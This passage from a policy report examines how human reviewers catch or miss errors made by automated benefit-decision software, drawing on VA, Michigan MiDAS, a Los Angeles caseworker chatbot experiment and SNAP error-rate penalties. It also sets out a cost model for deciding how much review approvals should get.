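Raters decided 16 of the 60 claims (27 percent) wrongly. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about one in six to a little over one in three.

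One of the wrong decisions was an approval. A rater has to find the veteran's predominant (most common or prevailing) blood pressure. The summary sheet showed two readings, one of them high enough for an increase. It omitted a third reading from the same day, which was in the treatment records and was too low. The rater apparently looked only at the sheet and granted the increase, although only one of the three readings supported it.

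The veteran's case closely resembles that of the mother with the misread pay stub. Software left out a figure, a person with full authority approved the result, and the veteran had no reason to complain. Unlike the mother, the veteran would probably not have to repay the money.

The main cause of the wrong decisions was a manager's guidance, not bad summary sheets. Early in the project, the manager had emailed raters that one reading could be enough if it fit the other evidence, although the VA's manual required three readings in a disability exam. When VA staff later rechecked 35 claims that raters had decided on a single reading, 27 needed correction. A second rater who had read the same email would probably have made the same mistakes.

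The raters reached the right result in at least 12 of the 28 claims with faulty sheets, since only 16 decisions were wrong in all. Some raters may have found the missing evidence. In other cases, the fault may not have mattered, for instance if the software left out a prescription that didn't affect the rating. VA OIG also had no matching sample of claims that raters decided without the software, so its figures can't be used to tell whether the software made decisions better or worse.

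The VA's internal reviewers checked 167 of the 183 summary sheets and reported 100 percent accuracy, even for sheets that the inspector general found faulty. A contractor later examined 37 sheets and found errors on every one. A manager suggested that the internal reviewers were the wrong people for the job because they weren't experts in automation. The VA's regular quality program had checked only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors in them.

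### Fraud findings in Michigan

A much larger comparison comes from Michigan's MiDAS system, which decided most of its fraud cases alone and sent the others to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later rechecked 62,784 cases in which it had penalized someone who did not appeal, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

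| Who made the original finding? | Cases rechecked | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

The better-known error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier, partial check of 22,427 cases, which Associated Press (2017) reported.

An error rate of 44 percent is dreadful for accusations that a person had looked at. But it doesn't show how many false accusations the investigators stopped, because anyone they cleared never got a penalty and so isn't in the table. Suppose the computer sent them the same mix of cases that it decided alone, with 85 false accusations and 15 true ones in every 100. If they confirmed all 15 true ones, they would have to let through about 12 false ones to produce the state's figure:

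12 ÷ (12 + 15) = 0.44

The reviewers would then have cleared the other 73 people, or 86 percent of those falsely accused. But the computer may have sent them stronger cases, in which case they would have caught far fewer errors. The state's figures fit either explanation.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the state's reasons for the reversals, which help show what the investigators missed. By May 2017, the state had rechecked about half of the cases in which staff had some involvement. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged yearly income.

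If a roofer earned $6,500 in five weeks and claimed benefits for the other eight, the computer averages the earnings over all 13 weeks and gets a misleading $500 a week. An investigator who repeats the averaging gets the same figure. Only a weekly breakdown from the employer would expose the mistake, and the agency said such breakdowns were often hard to get.

A reversal doesn't always mean the person was innocent. The agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, so it may have cleared some people who did hide wages. In another 15 percent of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. Some of those accusations might never have gone out if an investigator had reached the claimant first.

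According to the agency's final review, most of the reversals in the whole recheck involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Their cases therefore began with a wrong approval. An investigator could avoid accusing them of fraud, but by then the state had overpaid them.

### What happens when the software is wrong

A randomized experiment can show what the same workers would have decided without the software, which field records can't. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and other programs but don't decide their cases.

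Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes found in SNAP's quality control reviews. For each question, 94 caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion, while a control group of 31 answered without one. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 percent.

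Caseworkers without the chatbot answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, while those who saw its suggestions averaged 70 percent. But the effect of each suggestion depended heavily on whether it was correct. The table covers the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Right answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With an incorrect suggestion |
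|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on the easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer alone. On those questions, the chatbot must be right quite often before it helps at all. If *p* is the share of its suggestions that are correct, it breaks even when

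0.85*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.75

which gives *p* = 0.82. On the hard questions, the same calculation gives only about 0.17, because caseworkers who usually get the answer wrong have little to lose from bad advice. The result for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them.

Comparing a pay stub with the income on a screen is easy. If caseworkers checking pay stubs behave as they did in this experiment, a wrong figure from the software could mislead many who would have read the stub correctly on their own. An agency would do better to have workers enter the income from the stub before they see the software's figure.

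The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, whatever the chatbot's quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores, and the suggestions did not save them time.

They also rejected a lot of correct advice. With chatbots that were right at least 96 percent of the time, they averaged only 76 percent accuracy, so giving a human the final say lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in this setting. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and think it comes from a lack of trust. In a benefits office, the same habit could lead a worker to overrule a correct approval and deny food benefits to an eligible family.

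SNAP eligibility workers would probably do better than these participants did. They get more training in SNAP and don't have to know a dozen other programs. They can also open the policy manual or the case file, whereas the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. But the participants didn't have a full caseload waiting, and more than a third of them still failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely.

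Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarizes an evaluation that included a randomized trial, apparently the same one, and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less as the pilot went on.

### Do people trust software more than they trust a colleague?

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and didn't find it. They showed participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

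In a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

These findings are compatible with the results from Los Angeles because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to software more than to a person, while the chatbot experiment compared bad advice with no advice. If a worker accepts a wrong income figure, it harms the mother equally whether it came from a computer or a colleague. Selective adherence is also a concern because reviewers could question a refusal for one applicant and accept the same refusal for another.

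Reviewers can do better when they know something the software doesn't. Researchers who studied workers screening child abuse reports found that they usually overrode a risk score when it was wrong, especially when it made a child seem safer than the other evidence did. Their decisions also reduced the disparities that the score alone would have produced, apparently because they considered facts the score didn't include.

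### Can human review make bad software look safe?

Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), argues that such policies can do harm. They assume that people will spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people often can't. The policies still make the software seem safe, so an agency can adopt a system it could not otherwise have defended. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

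The VA project shows how this can happen. In late 2022, managers asked the department's lawyers about the risk of relying on one blood pressure reading. The lawyers saw little risk, partly because raters had to review all the evidence in the file meticulously, whatever the summary sheet showed. But raters didn't always do so, and some had told the inspector general's team that there was a risk of claims being decided from the sheet alone. The lawyers also hadn't consulted a doctor. The VA later obtained a medical opinion that one reading was not enough.

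Green wants agencies to prove, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the people overseeing it are able to do so. The public would then have a say in whether the agency goes ahead.

The usual reply is that review works if agencies organize it properly. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports people fighting technology-driven cuts to benefits. They want reviewers to have training, relevant information, enough time to analyze a decision and the power to overturn it. They also want agencies to keep checking whether reviewers challenge the software.

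Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban claim that human oversight improves results, but their source is Green's article, and Green's main argument there is that oversight often fails. They acknowledge that research doesn't yet show which kinds of review work in benefits programs or what training reviewers need. Their advice is therefore more a set of sensible precautions than a tested method.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban agree with Green on many points. They think the best way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate and to avoid it if it isn't. They also want people who receive benefits to help decide whether an agency buys the software and how it uses it. The two sides disagree mostly about what agencies should do before there is evidence that human oversight works. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would require oversight and improve it through monitoring, while Green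 would require that evidence before an agency uses the software.

Green has the better argument for software that is new to an agency. The VA used its summary sheets for more than a year, and expanded the project, before anyone established how many were wrong. But his criticism doesn't justify removing people from systems already in use. In Michigan, 44 percent of the findings that passed the investigators were wrong, compared with 85 percent for the computer on its own, so removing the investigators because of their errors would have been reckless.

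### What reviewers need

The evidence most strongly supports giving reviewers information they can check for themselves. In Michigan, the investigators used the same quarterly wages as the computer, so their review could add little. At the VA, the reading that would have prevented the wrong increase was in another record, which the rater had to find.

Software can help with this by pointing to its evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, in which a court rules for one side because the other never responded. The assistant cited the passages in the file that supported its findings. Across 204 paired reviews, people using it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people working alone and finished faster. In the mother's case, the software could show the income it recorded next to the line of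 the pay stub it read.

Citations to the case file don't help a reviewer notice that a document is missing from it. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which drew on training materials from Colorado's labor department, warns that AI tends to fill gaps in a case with assumptions. For example, a woman might write in her unemployment claim that she quit after her hours changed, but not whether she first asked her employer to change them back. A trained adjudicator would call and ask. If the software instead drafts the decision as though she hadn't asked her employer, the reviewer sees an account that looks complete and may not realize that a fact is missing.

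Reviewers need training on the software as well as the benefit rules. The VA's internal reviewers had experience checking claims, but they approved summary sheets that a contractor would probably have rejected. It might have helped to show them examples of the software's typical mistakes, such as an oxygen level in the blood pressure column, but nobody tested this.

Reviewers also need a way to challenge the rule they apply. An investigator in Michigan with full power to clear the roofer might still have believed that averaging his wages was the correct method. The state stopped the practice only after the US Department of Labor disallowed it. It might have stopped sooner if investigators could have reported that averaging kept producing implausible results and someone had been required to answer them.

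There is less direct evidence on how review time affects the number of errors caught. The chatbot experiment didn't vary how long people had, and neither the VA nor Michigan published figures on how long each decision took. A worker with three minutes will presumably miss errors she would find in ten, but an agency would have to measure how many.

### Measuring people and software together

Stanford's Ho and colleagues argue that measuring error rates is a legal duty as well as good management, because the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* depends partly on the risk of error. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't know that risk, or whether a person or a computer increases it.

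A useful test would compare the worker alone, the software alone and the two together. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers scored 49 percent alone and 76 percent with the best chatbots, but the chatbots alone would have scored at least 96 percent. Without that last figure, the arrangement would seem to work well. An agency that compared only the last two figures might remove the caseworkers, but a sensible one would first find out why they rejected so much good advice.

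It would also test the software on realistic work. The chatbot that the company Nava built for these caseworkers answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76 percent of a smaller set that it had to answer in its own words.

Ho and colleagues cite the Internal Revenue Service as proof that a large agency can do this kind of evaluation. The agency assessed its taxpayer telephone help line as it gradually added automated assistance.

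However, *Mathews* is about the risk of wrongly taking something away. An agency that measured only this risk would count every eligible family it refused but ignore the mother's extra $120 a month. It would have to record errors in both directions to protect her.

### Are approvals harder to review than denials?

There are good reasons to think so, but this is an inference, because none of these studies tested the same reviewers on comparable errors in both adverse actions and approvals.

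An appeal against a refusal can reveal mistakes the reviewer missed, often by bringing out facts the agency didn't have. In the year ending in September 2016, judges in Michigan reversed or changed the unemployment agency's decision in 41 percent of the cases before them. Appeals also settled nearly 5,000 of the MiDAS fraud cases. Each successful appeal gives an agency a chance to learn what its reviewers overlooked. A wrong approval prompts no appeal, so a worker could approve claims based on misread pay stubs for months and believe she was doing well.

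Habit may make this worse. In the chatbot experiment, people who had agreed with the suggestions more often were more likely to agree with the next one. Suppose a worker signs 50 approvals a day and, on average, one is wrong. After a few weeks, she may expect every case to be correct. Denials could have the same effect if most of them were right, but applicants' objections would at least interrupt the routine.

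A reviewer considering an approval also hears only one side, because the applicant wants the benefit, the software recommends it, and nobody argues against it. Default judgments are similar because the other party is absent. In that study, the assistant's citations increased reviewers' rejection rate for requests with certain major errors by 33 percentage points. So reviewers can find mistakes that nobody has complained about if something directs them to the evidence.

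Reviewers may, however, catch some errors in approvals more easily than errors in denials. A worker can find the error in the mother's approval by looking at one document, whereas someone reviewing a procedural denial may have to discover that a form arrived but was misfiled. SNAP workers might also examine approvals more closely than denials because high payment error rates will cost states money.

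A wrong approval therefore seems more likely to stay hidden once a reviewer has missed it. It is unknown whether reviewers are also more likely to miss it.

An agency could test whether reviewers catch errors with a fairly simple experiment. It could take 200 old SNAP files with incomes known to be correct, then lower the recorded income by $400 in 50 of them and raise it by $400 in another 50. Workers would review all 200 at their normal pace without knowing which files had errors. The agency would count how many of the lowered and raised incomes workers caught, how many correct files they wrongly changed, and how many minutes they spent. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends a similar design for hiring software, in which some people work alone, others see the software's prediction, and a third group sees both the prediction and the evidence for it.

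## How much review should approvals get?

Reviewing an approval is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes and the money it costs. That depends mainly on how likely the approval is to be wrong, so a state should review some approvals much more closely than others. US states now have a strong financial incentive to check approvals, but that incentive gives them little reason to avoid wrongly turning away eligible families.

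### A simple model

On average, an extra review before payment pays when

p·c·H > R + D + (1 − p)·f·L

The left side is the harm the review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes. All the values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the approval is wrong | Unknown |
| c | Share of wrong approvals the reviewer catches | 0.5 |
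| H | Harm from a wrong approval that nobody catches | $1,080 |
| R | Staff cost of one review | $25 |
| D | Harm to the household from the delay | $5 |
| f | Share of correct approvals the reviewer wrongly reverses | 0.02 |
| L | Loss to a household from a wrong reversal | $600 |

H is the debt of the mother with the misread pay stub after nine months. R pays for about half an hour of a worker's time, and L is two months without a $300 benefit. With these values, review pays when

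540p > 30 + 12(1 − p)

552p > 42

p > 0.076

So the extra review is worth its cost if more than about 7.6 percent of approvals are wrong. If reviewers catch only a quarter of the mistakes, the threshold rises to about 14.9 percent. Field studies don't give a reliable catch rate, so an agency should try several values of c before relying on the result.

A narrower check can be worthwhile at a much lower error rate. Suppose a worker spends two minutes comparing the pay stub with the income on the screen. This costs about $1.60, causes no real delay, and might wrongly reverse only 0.5 percent of correct approvals. Even if it catches only a quarter of all mistakes, the check is worth doing once 1.7 percent of approvals are wrong. A full second review is harder to justify. Supervisors in Kansas said one can take up to an hour, according to Thorn, Baier and colleagues' 2025 study for USDA, *Understanding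 Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy*. At $48 an hour, with the other values unchanged, an hour-long review is worth doing only if more than 11.8 percent of approvals are wrong.

H, the harm from a wrong approval, is the hardest value to choose. If the state finds only one in ten overpayments like the mother's $1,080, the average debt is $108, and review is worth its cost only if at least 64 percent of approvals are wrong. An average of $1,080 makes sense only if H also includes lost public money, because the government loses that amount whenever the mistake goes unnoticed. For other mistakes, $1,080 is too low. If a wrong approval would cost a family $5,000, perhaps because it gave up a health plan, review is worth its cost when more than 1.7 percent of approvals are wrong.

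The model leaves out dignity. A woman who has already sent in her pay stubs may feel accused when the agency asks for them again, even if it approves her the next day. The model also uses averages, which can hide unequal effects. Reviewers might wrongly reverse 1 percent of approvals for English speakers and 6 percent for people who need an interpreter. Losing $600 does more damage to a family with no savings than to one that can borrow from relatives. An agency should therefore calculate f and L for different groups, and it might reject a review that does more good than harm on average but keeps turning away people from the same groups.

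### How much delay is acceptable?

A SNAP review has to fit within the 30-day limit for getting benefits to an eligible household, or the 7-day limit for expedited service, which is for people with almost no money. If the last document arrives on day 27, a three-day wait for a supervisor uses up the remaining time.

Utah tried to limit the delay by holding flagged cases for 24 hours while a central team reviewed them. The software flagged so many that the team seldom reached a case in time. Households waited a day, and most wrong payments still went out and had to be corrected the following month. Utah dropped the hold in 2024.

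Pressure to finish cases can also turn a review into a formality. In Virginia, workers can't issue benefits until they respond to the software's warnings about possible errors. If they think a warning doesn't apply, they have to explain why, but some type "N/A" or "X" because other clients are waiting. Thorn and colleagues heard similar complaints elsewhere. Some workers said time spent on flagged cases left them less time for other cases, so a review can delay unflagged cases too.

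A late payment can harm a family even if the state eventually pays the full amount, because the family needs food in the meantime. If a longer wait raised D from $5 to $50, review would be worthwhile only if more than 15.8 percent of approvals were wrong. For a household that qualifies for expedited service, even $50 may be too low.

Michelle Flowers, a mother of four in Arizona, said it took her eight months to get her SNAP benefits back after they lapsed. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance* reports that Arizona had tightened its vetting to comply with the 2025 law and that its SNAP enrollment fell by half, or nearly 500,000 people. Analysts told the newspaper that some of them were eligible. Staff cuts and new eligibility rules also contributed, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of review alone. Flowers's experience shows how serious a long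 delay can be, but it is little evidence of the harm from a wait of a day or two.

### Four ways to review 10,000 approvals

Suppose a state approves benefits in 10,000 cases and sets the amount $120 a month too high in 500 of them. It could have a second person sign off on every approval, review only the risky ones, review a random sample, or pay everyone immediately and correct mistakes early.

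To select risky cases, the example uses a Kansas checklist based on features such as household size and earnings. Thorn and colleagues applied its criteria to older cases that quality control had already examined. The checklist would have flagged 14 percent of the cases with errors and 5 percent of those without. At those rates, it flags 70 wrong approvals and 475 correct ones in the example, so about 13 percent of the flagged approvals are wrong, which is enough to make a review worthwhile.

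Suppose the state tries to correct mistakes early by comparing its cases with newer income records. The comparison flags 60 percent of the wrong approvals and 10 percent of the correct ones, and a worker reviews the flagged cases while payments continue. The worker corrects half the mistakes after two months, when each household owes $240 instead of the $1,080 it would have owed after nine months.

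| Form of review | Cases reviewed | Mistakes caught, out of 500 | Correct approvals wrongly reversed | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every case | 10,000 | 250 | 190 | −$144,000 |
| Review of risky cases | 545 | 35 | About 10 | +$16,000 |
| Random sample of 5 percent | 500 | 12 or 13 | About 10 | −$7,000 |
| Automatic approval with early correction | 1,250 | 150 | 19 | +$83,000 |

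Signing off on every case catches the most mistakes but does the worst overall, because 95 percent of the reviews are of correct approvals. If 10 percent of approvals were wrong, signing off on every case would come out $132,000 ahead. An agency therefore needs to know roughly how many of its approvals are wrong before it can choose sensibly how much to review.

Reviewing only risky cases takes little work, but here it misses 430 of the 500 wrong approvals. Flagging more cases catches more mistakes but leads to many unnecessary reviews. When Thorn and colleagues tested Rhode Island's tool, it missed few cases with errors but also flagged many correct ones. Risk criteria can also go out of date. Utah eventually found that the cases it had labeled error-prone had fewer errors than others.

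Some evidence suggests that flagging reduces errors, but it is weak because it comes from only one state. Thorn and colleagues compared Minnesota, which introduced a tool in 2016, with six states and territories that had none. They estimated that the tool lowered Minnesota's payment error rate by 1.4 percentage points. But in a separate test of Minnesota's rate over time, the rate stayed below its median for three quarters in a row, short of the eight they had set as a sign of success.

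Reviewing the random sample loses a little money directly, but it shows the agency how many approvals are wrong and which errors the risk criteria miss. If the review exposed a software fault that would cause 100 wrong approvals in the next batch, fixing the fault would prevent $108,000 in overpayments. For the same reason, Canada's immigration department already sends some of the applications its software selects for approval to full human review.

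Early correction does best in the example because nobody waits for food and most of the debt never builds up. The 60 percent is invented, but the state would still break even with a match that picked out only 18 percent of the wrong approvals. The bigger problem is getting income records in time, because employers' quarterly wage reports may arrive after several months of overpayments. Connecticut does something similar without a new match. Its supervisors each review 20 cases a month after benefits have gone out, and workers try to fix any errors before the next payment.

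Early correction reduces a debt but doesn't remove it, because the SNAP agency would normally still claim the $240. It also works poorly when the harm is hard to undo, as when someone is wrongly exempted from the work requirement, so a worker should check exemptions from that requirement before approval.

For most SNAP approvals, a combination of checks is probably best. The worker who already certifies each new household can make the two-minute check, and a second person can review the cases most likely to be wrong or to do lasting harm. The state can pay everyone else promptly, look for mistakes within weeks, and use a random sample to test whether the system is working.

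### Why states now scrutinize approvals

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of it.

| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6 percent | Nothing |
| 6 percent to just under 8 percent | 5 percent |
| 8 percent to just under 10 percent | 10 percent |
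| 10 percent or more | 15 percent |

The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent. A state's share for the first year of payments depends on its rate for either 2025 or 2026, but according to Brookings, a state above 13.32 percent in fiscal 2025 pays nothing until fiscal 2029. A state at 12 percent could therefore owe 15 percent of its benefit costs while a state at 14 percent owes nothing.

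AEI, a conservative-leaning research institute, defends the requirement as a blunt but necessary tool (2026). It notes that error rates averaged 6.6 percent from 2017 to 2019, which suggests that many states can do better. It is also reasonable to ask the agencies that calculate benefits to bear some of the cost of their errors. But Congress has also made review more expensive for states. From fiscal 2027, the federal government pays 25 percent of their administrative costs instead of 50 percent, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026). The state's share of a $25 review therefore rises from $12.50 to $18.75.

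The payment error rate can't serve as p in the model, because it measures the share of dollars paid in error, while p is the share of approvals that are wrong. Suppose two states each pay 100 households $300 a month, or $30,000 per state. In the first, 20 households get $60 too much. In the second, four households get $300 but should get nothing. Both states overpay $1,200, or 4 percent of their benefits, but p is 20 percent in the first and 4 percent in the second.

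The rate also differs from p in what it includes. It adds underpayments to overpayments. In fiscal 2024, underpayments were 1.67 percent of benefits and overpayments were 9.26 percent, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*. The rate also includes mistakes that arise after an approval, such as a raise the household never reported, which a reviewer could not have caught beforehand. It leaves out small errors, and a Kentucky official put the tolerance at $58 in K105's *Feds will fully cover Kentucky SNAP benefits into 2028 fiscal year*. An overpayment of $50 a month would fall below that tolerance, although the household would owe $450 after nine months.

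### AI checks in Michigan, Nevada and other states

Michigan's SNAP payment error rate was 9.89 percent in fiscal 2025. The state could owe about $300 million for fiscal 2028, and it is spending $37.5 million to lower the rate (McClallen, 2026, *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*). Part of its response is the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors before a worker approves a case.

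David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told state senators in March 2026 that the department had done 17,500 of these reviews in three months. He also said the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan Public reports that this amount came from about 1,500 case reads, while Blake links it to all 17,500 reviews. That makes a large difference:

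$150,000 ÷ 1,500 = $100 per case

$150,000 ÷ 17,500 = about $9 per case

Both figures depend on the department's own claim about potential errors. Nobody can tell whether the reviews are worth their cost without knowing how many of those errors workers confirmed and whether the amounts are monthly.

Michigan also uses optical character recognition to read pay stubs, and a person can verify the result. If the software misread the mother's stub, MiCARA could help by comparing her recorded income with the original document. It would be much less useful if it only checked that income against other entries based on the same misreading.

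Blake's article draws on Rebecca Plevin's article for Proof News. According to Blake, Michigan officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. A spokesperson told Proof News that the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. That gives some protection against the software denying anyone by itself, but a worker may still stop a correct approval because of a wrong flag.

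In a July 2026 letter, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, the ACLU of Michigan asked for the missing evidence, including records of false or unreliable results and the criteria the tool uses. It also asked whether employees can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. A worker who sees only "income may be wrong" has to search the whole file, but can simply compare the two conflicting figures if the tool shows them.

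Nevada uses software from the analytics company SAS to give existing cases a monthly risk score, so workers can start with the cases that are most likely to be wrong or that involve the most money. SAS (2026) says Nevada risked a $52 million penalty, and that workers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months of results. It also says that lower error rates will help families get their full benefits and avoid debts.

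SAS has an interest in presenting its product favorably, and it gives no matching figure for underpayments or false flags. Nevada has said the system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, according to Blake. If an outside audit confirmed that, Nevada would be a good example of early correction, because its workers review the cases of people who are already receiving benefits.

Other states are following. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same SAS technology and expects to have it fully working by early 2027. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) reports that Florida lawmakers set aside $4 million for a vendor that uses machine learning, and that Democratic lawmakers have questioned the plan.

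In the state budget, Florida's lawmakers instructed the vendor to get the error rate low enough to eliminate the state's share of the cost. The lawmakers didn't specify whether the software would only flag cases or could decide them, Garcia notes in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families*. They also removed money to modernize the state's aging eligibility system, for which the agency had requested nearly $50 million, so Florida may pay to find errors that a better system would have prevented.

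### When review protects the budget instead

A state that wants to avoid the federal penalty will value a review differently from a household that wants to avoid debt. Suppose a state pays out $3 billion a year in SNAP benefits. With an error rate of 6.1 percent, it owes 5 percent of that, or $150 million. At 5.9 percent, it owes nothing. The difference between the two rates is only $6 million in wrong payments, so each dollar of error the state avoids saves it

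$150 million ÷ $6 million = $25

Near the threshold, preventing a $1,080 overpayment like the mother's is worth about $27,000 to the state. Lowering the rate from 9.1 to 8.9 percent saves the state nothing, although the households spared from debt benefit just as much.

The state also loses no money when a reviewer wrongly turns a family away. The payment error rate doesn't include wrongful denials, and a state that pays part of the benefits saves money on each one. In the model, the state could set L at zero and H at $27,000. A review could then look well worth its cost even if it made many eligible families go hungry.

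The ACLU of Michigan argues that this gives states an incentive to err toward denial. The incentive is real, but mainly for refusing or closing a case. Cutting a benefit by $120 too much counts as an error, while closing the case over a missing document removes the household from the measure. So a state under pressure may find it safer to keep asking a family for proof than to estimate the family's income and pay.

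Some states already chose cases for review partly by their effect on the error rate. Thorn and colleagues found that five of the six states they studied closely used the size of the benefit to select cases. Some employees said the states did this because a mistake in a large benefit affects the rate more, not because such a mistake is more likely. Knezek told Michigan's senators that households of one or two people have the most errors, but larger households have the biggest errors in dollars. A state trying to help the most people would therefore look first at small households, even though looking at large ones would do more to lower its error rate.

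The two aims often overlap. An overpayment of $120 a month is above the tolerance, so a state that corrects it lowers its error rate and spares the mother a debt. Michigan's and Nevada's figures don't show that the states' tools have harmed eligible families, but a falling error rate wouldn't rule that out.

Suppose two states each review 1,000 flagged approvals, of which 130 are wrong, and each catches 65 of the mistakes. The first state wrongly stops 2 percent of the 870 correct approvals, or about 17 families, and the second wrongly stops 20 percent, or 174. With the model's original values, the first state's reviews do about $30,000 more good than harm, while the second's do about $64,000 more harm than good. If the second state turned its 174 families away completely, both states could report about the same improvement in payment accuracy.

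To tell these states apart, someone has to track flagged cases to their final outcomes. Four of the six states in Thorn and colleagues' case studies didn't do this. Wisconsin did better, with a dashboard that shows the overpayments and underpayments its reviewers catch. The ACLU of Michigan has asked for the number of applications the tool examined and the share that ended in grants, denials or recalculations. Those totals would help, but they wouldn't give the rate of wrongly stopped approvals, because a denial may be correct.

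A state could estimate that rate by randomly sampling the approvals that reviewers stopped or reduced. An independent reviewer who hadn't seen the software's flag would contact each household and decide the case again. The state should also record how many days each review added, whether the decision missed the 7-day or 30-day deadline, and how many of the households turned away after review came back and qualified within three months. It should publish the results separately for groups such as disabled people and applicants with limited English.

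States could build some of this on existing reviews. Federal quality control already samples decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits, as the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services explains to recipients. If Michigan recorded whether MiCARA had flagged each sampled case, it could compare the rates of wrongful denial with and without a flag. A higher rate among flagged cases would give the state reason to examine those denials first, but it wouldn't prove that the tool caused the errors, because flagged cases may be harder to begin with.
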